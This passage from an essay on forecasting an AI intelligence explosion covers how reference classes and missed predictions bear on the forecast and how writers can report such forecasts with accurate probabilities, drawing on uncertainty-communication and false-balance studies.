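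Thorstad would add to the table the many fields of research in which ideas have become harder to find. That class is much larger than the others and is evidence for slower growth. But people did nearly all of that research, so it can't show what happens when the researchers also improve.

A forecaster who can't choose between reference classes can average them. Giving equal weight to the 80 percent for computing and the 33 percent for runaway growth yields about 57 percent. An average can't exceed the highest estimate in it, so no weighting of the classes in this table can reach 95 percent. By Laplace's rule, a reference class would need 18 successes and no failures to justify 95 percent, and 98 successes and no failures to justify 99 percent. No one has found 18 past cases that resemble an intelligence explosion. Near-certainty would have to come from knowing how AI improves itself, which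 can't be learned from past cases.

### What a missed date is evidence against

Simon's forecast that machines would do all human work by 1985 was wrong, but its failure barely lowers the probability that they some day will. Suppose someone in 1965 thought it 80 percent likely that such machines would eventually arrive, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that if they were going to arrive, there was a 15 percent chance they would do so by 1985. Seeing none by 1985 was then 85 percent likely if the machines were eventually coming and certain if they were not. The odds fall to 4 × 0.85, or 3.4 to 1, which lowers the probability from 80 to about 77 percent.

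Armstrong and Sotala's fifteen failed predictions amount to one piece of evidence, because they all failed for the same reason, which is that nobody had built the machine yet. Critics sometimes treat each missed date as separate evidence. Multiplying by 0.85 for each prediction would lower the probability to 26 percent, but it would count the same fact fifteen times.

The result is very different for someone who shared Simon's confidence. If they had thought the machines were 90 percent likely to arrive by 1985, assuming they were ever coming, the missed date should have lowered their odds of an eventual arrival from 4 to 1 (80 percent) to 0.4 to 1 (about 29 percent). A missed date counts heavily against a claim that something will eventually happen when the reasons for believing the claim also implied the date. Von Foerster's curve is the clearest example, because the same equation produced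 both the runaway growth and the year 2026. Kurzweil's missed predictions for 2019 also count against his law of accelerating returns, because he used it to make them.

Missed dates also make the people who gave them less credible, which is a reason to rely less on their agreement. If researchers who speak in public have tended to put AI about twenty years away whatever the year, their agreement on a date is weak evidence. Their agreement that AI will eventually arrive is better evidence, if what Fye and colleagues found for other technologies also holds for AI.

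Past forecasting errors affect Good's and Chalmers's arguments least, because neither depends on a particular year. Chalmers allows centuries for human-level AI, so the sixty years since Simon's forecast are only a small part of the time he allows. For the same reason, recent progress that was faster than forecast doesn't prove him right. It makes early dates for human-level AI more plausible, but it is much weaker evidence about whether growth will keep accelerating once AI has taken over the research.

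## How a writer should state the prediction

Most people learn what AI researchers expect from journalists, columnists and bloggers, who have to fit a survey or an argument into a sentence or two. A writer who wants that sentence to match the evidence can work through five steps:

1. Name the claim. AI-assisted AI research, autonomous self-improvement, an intelligence explosion and the Singularity need different words.
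2. Give the date, or say that there isn't one, and keep any conditions.
3. Say who holds the view, how many people answered and when, and what probability they gave.
4. Show whether the sentence reports somebody's opinion or endorses it.
5. Check the source's record and interests, and mention anything that would change how far readers trust the source.

Even specialists can give a timeframe for a prediction without making clear what they expect to happen. After METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he worried "humanity might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". Zvi quotes a reply from roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name, saying that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others use them to mean a gradual loss of influence.

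Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. He and the other contributors to the group's forecast think a superhuman AI researcher is likely that year. But they put the chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, and they assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. A reporter who quotes Kokotajlo's sentence should include the odds, the assumption and the group's mixed forecasting record. A reporter who writes that a company head thinks the Singularity has begun should mention that the company sells AI.

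### What a headline left out

PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* covers the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. Anyone repeating the headline from memory might shorten it to "AI experts predict human-level AI by 2047". The table compares the shortened headline with the survey and the full article.

| Words in the short version | What the survey found | What the article kept |
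|---|---|---|
| "AI experts" | 1,714 of the 2,778 participants answered this question, in October 2023 | the 2,778, but not the date |
| "predict" | a 50% chance, so it was just as likely to take longer | the 50% |
| "human-level AI" | unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | the definition |
| "by 2047" | feasible by 2047, if science continues without major disruption | feasibility, but not the condition |
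| a single date | 2116 for all occupations, again with a 50% chance | 2116, but not the 50% |

The article is much better than its headline. But it said researchers had released the survey that month, without mentioning that the answers were two years old. It also presented the gap between 2047 and 2116 as a sign of a long lag between technical feasibility and changes in society. Both questions included instructions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so the gap shows such a lag only if respondents disregarded those instructions.

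Grace and colleagues also warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting AI, a distinction that "AI experts" hides.

The "could" in the original headline is accurate but vague. The same survey gave a 10 percent chance of such machines by 2027, so "could arrive by 2027" would have been equally true. A better headline would be "AI researchers in 2023: even odds machines could beat humans at every task by 2047". This includes the survey year and the probability, and uses "could" to mean that machines would be able to do the tasks. The first paragraph can give the condition and the later date for occupations.

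### How readers take probability words

A writer short of space may prefer "very likely" to a number. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested how people understand such phrases. They asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 climate report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability its authors meant.

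One group saw only the probability words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range beside every probability word, either the IPCC's own or a narrower one.

The IPCC used "very likely" for probabilities above 90 percent, but a quarter of volunteers took it to mean less than 70 percent. When the sentence didn't include numbers, the median estimate was 86 percent for "very likely" and 33 percent for "very unlikely", which should mean under 10 percent. When it did, the medians were 90 percent for "very likely" and 17 percent for "very unlikely". Across all the terms, including numbers reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53 to 41 percent.

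Access to the definitions helped much less. Only 6 percent of the people who could consult them gave a range for "very likely" entirely within the IPCC's, compared with 3 percent of those who couldn't. A writer who defines "nearly certain" in a footnote therefore shouldn't expect many readers to apply the definition, and it is safer to put the number beside the phrase, as in "nearly certain (at least 95 percent)."

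*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study with 25 samples, 17 languages and almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people interpreted the IPCC's statements of probability as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words reduced the error. According to Fordham University, numbers helped most with the most extreme words, doubling the rate of correct readings. Even so, Verma, Howgego and Padma report that only 40 percent of the people who saw the numbers gave answers that matched the IPCC's meaning. Budescu suggested to them that some people's own beliefs about the climate had influenced their answers. Strong opinions about AI may likewise influence how readers interpret a forecast of the Singularity.

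A writer who gives a number should also define the event clearly, because two readers could accept "a 70 percent chance of the Singularity" and expect different things. In the 2009 experiment, people gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days than in one about a sea level four metres higher. Budescu and colleagues suspected that the vagueness of "most extreme" contributed to this, though they noted that the sentences differed in other ways. They advise writers to define events as precisely as possible and to use probability terms mainly for unambiguous events.

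### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Some journalists leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will stop trusting them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, with 5,780 people, that tested whether this happens. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, another saw the figure with a minimum and maximum, and a third saw it with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

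| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a sentence about uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance. When van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, the range did slightly reduce trust in the number, but the sentence reduced it more than three times as much. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source.

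The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, in a live article about a rise in British unemployment to 3.9 percent. Readers who saw "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" after the figure considered it slightly less certain than other readers did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians who produced it about as much. In the experiments that tested "estimated" by itself, adding the word didn't make people see the figure as any less certain.

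These experiments were about present and past facts, and van der Bles and colleagues acknowledge that people may find uncertainty about the future harder to handle. Stating a range never increased trust. Still, the results are a good reason to prefer a range to a vague warning. For the AI survey, a reporter could write "2047 (2040 to 2057, depending on how the question was worded)" instead of "around 2047, although nobody really knows".

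### Three versions of one sentence

Almost every part of the sentence "Researchers agree that self-modifying AI is an eventual certainty" is vague or inaccurate. It doesn't specify which researchers, and "agree" could mean that they all think such AI is possible or that they are all sure of it. Self-modifying programs already exist, so the term doesn't distinguish the predicted AI from current software. "Eventual" sets no deadline, and "certainty" implies a probability of 100 percent, which no survey has found.

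A news report could say:

> In October 2026, Cybernews asked AI researchers about AI that can help build a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. About four in five of the 103 who answered said such AI already exists or will within 25 years. Cybernews did not ask how sure they were.

"About four in five" combines the researchers who said such AI already existed with those who expected it within 25 years. "103" shows that the poll was small, and "who answered" limits the result to the people polled rather than the whole field. "Said" is neutral, whereas "warned" or "revealed" would endorse the opinion. "Help build" and "little human help" keep Cybernews's loose definition, which falls short of autonomous self-improvement. "Already exists" has to stay because a quarter of the researchers chose that answer, and "within 25 years" gives a deadline.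 Without the last sentence, readers might mistake four researchers in five for an 80 percent probability.

A columnist can endorse the claim:

> I think there's about an 80 percent chance that AI will one day design better AI without human researchers. Many researchers agree that this is possible. I think it's likely because AI already does so much of the work.

"I think" makes the columnist responsible for the forecast. The 80 percent is an example, and a columnist should give their own figure. The figure follows "probably" because readers interpret words more accurately with a number nearby. "Without human researchers" means that the self-improvement is autonomous, and "one day" means that the forecast has no deadline. The researchers agree only that the event is possible, so the columnist needs a separate reason for "probably". Readers who find that reason weak can then reject the forecast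 without disagreeing with the researchers. A columnist who owns shares in an AI company should also disclose that.

In a technical essay, there is room for a definition and a condition:

> I think there is an 80% chance that AI systems will someday design and build more capable successors without human researchers, or a 90% chance if nothing permanently stops AI research. This prediction does not imply an intelligence explosion.

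"More capable" excludes programs that change their own code without improving, and "at some time" means that S has no deadline. "Credence" shows that 0.8 is a degree of belief, not a measured frequency. If S can't happen once research has permanently stopped, the two figures, again only examples, imply that the writer gives such a stop an 11 percent chance, because 0.9 × 0.89 is about 0.8. Readers can dispute that figure separately. The last sentence prevents them from applying the 0.8 to a stronger claim. The essay can leave "researchers agree" out of its main statement and discuss the surveys later as one piece of evidence.

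### Hedging and false balance

Hedging misleads when it hides what the writer believes. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5 percent chance and others a 50 percent chance. "May" is worse, because "AI may one day improve itself" is consistent with any probability above zero, so the writer can claim to have been right whatever happens.

Writers can also keep hedging a claim after the evidence supports it. By late 2026, "AI may one day speed up AI research" was misleading, since METR and the companies' own records support the claim that it already does. The size of the speed-up is still uncertain, so a careful writer would state that it is happening and then give METR's range.

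A writer can also understate evidence by giving a minority view as much space as a well-supported one. Reporters often present both sides of a dispute equally, sometimes because they have neither the time nor the expertise to check who is right. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how this affected coverage of global warming, using a random sample of 636 articles that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Of the 340 articles they classified by their treatment of human causes, 53 percent gave roughly equal attention to the views that people contributed to warming and that natural changes alone explained it. Another 35 percent presented both sides but emphasised the human contribution, the treatment closest to what climate scientists were saying.

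ScienceBlog reports that 78 percent of the articles were also balanced about what to do. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff confused what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection is fair, because scientists can establish that people are warming the planet but can't determine by measurement how much anyone should pay to stop it. Similarly, a reporter can treat AI's contribution to research as established and still give both sides equal space on whether governments should slow it down.

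Newspaper coverage has since improved. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined articles from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers across five countries. Of the 2,662 that discussed the causes of climate change, 90 percent were accurate and about 6 percent were falsely balanced. The paper also found that other authors often cited the 2004 study as evidence of a continuing problem. Writers who quote old AI surveys as if they showed current opinion make the same mistake.

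How much space to give each side of the AI debate depends on the claim. Only three of the 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll said that self-improving AI would never exist, so an article that gave their view half its space would misrepresent what the researchers think. Equal space is reasonable for an intelligence explosion, because the median researcher thought the argument for one had about even odds of being right. Sceptics of the Singularity deserve more space than their numbers alone would justify, because there are no direct measurements and a good argument from one philosopher can still change the probability a lot.

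### Whether high stakes justify stronger words

Some people would accept all this for ordinary news but not for a possible catastrophe, because they believe readers ignore a warning unless it sounds certain. Experiments on probability words give them some support. If readers take "very likely" to mean less than the writer intended, a stronger word might give them a more accurate belief. Budescu worried that this misreading would dilute the IPCC's message, but he proposed adding numbers, which corrects the misreading without overstating the probability.

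Neither Budescu and colleagues nor van der Bles and colleagues measured whether people acted on what they read. Confident language may well influence some readers more than a probability does, but it may not lead them to better decisions.

Exaggerating the chance of a catastrophe is unnecessary when the precaution is cheap and can lead to a bad decision when it is expensive. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a $10 billion precaution would certainly prevent it. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent, so a writer who thinks the chance is 20 percent gains nothing by claiming 95. If the precaution costs $500 billion, it is worth buying only if the chance is above 50 percent. Readers who believed the exaggerated figure would then spend $500 billion to avoid an expected loss of $200 billion. The same calculation supports Chalmers's view that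 even a 1 percent chance of a Singularity within a century justifies serious work on it.

Certainty about a date can also make preparations worse. Zvi, who thinks superintelligence might arrive in 2027 but isn't sure, says any plan that needs more time than that is bad. He is equally critical of plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback. People who had read that 2027 was certain would see no need for one.

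A writer who claims certainty also risks losing readers' trust if the prediction fails. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles says that presenting uncertain estimates as absolutes may cause resentment if people feel misled. If 2027 passes without an intelligence explosion, readers who were sure it would happen may dismiss a well-supported warning about 2030.

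A prediction can be frightening without being exaggerated. A writer could say, "I think there is a one in five chance that we lose control of AI, and we have no plan for it," and would not be exaggerating if they believed both claims.
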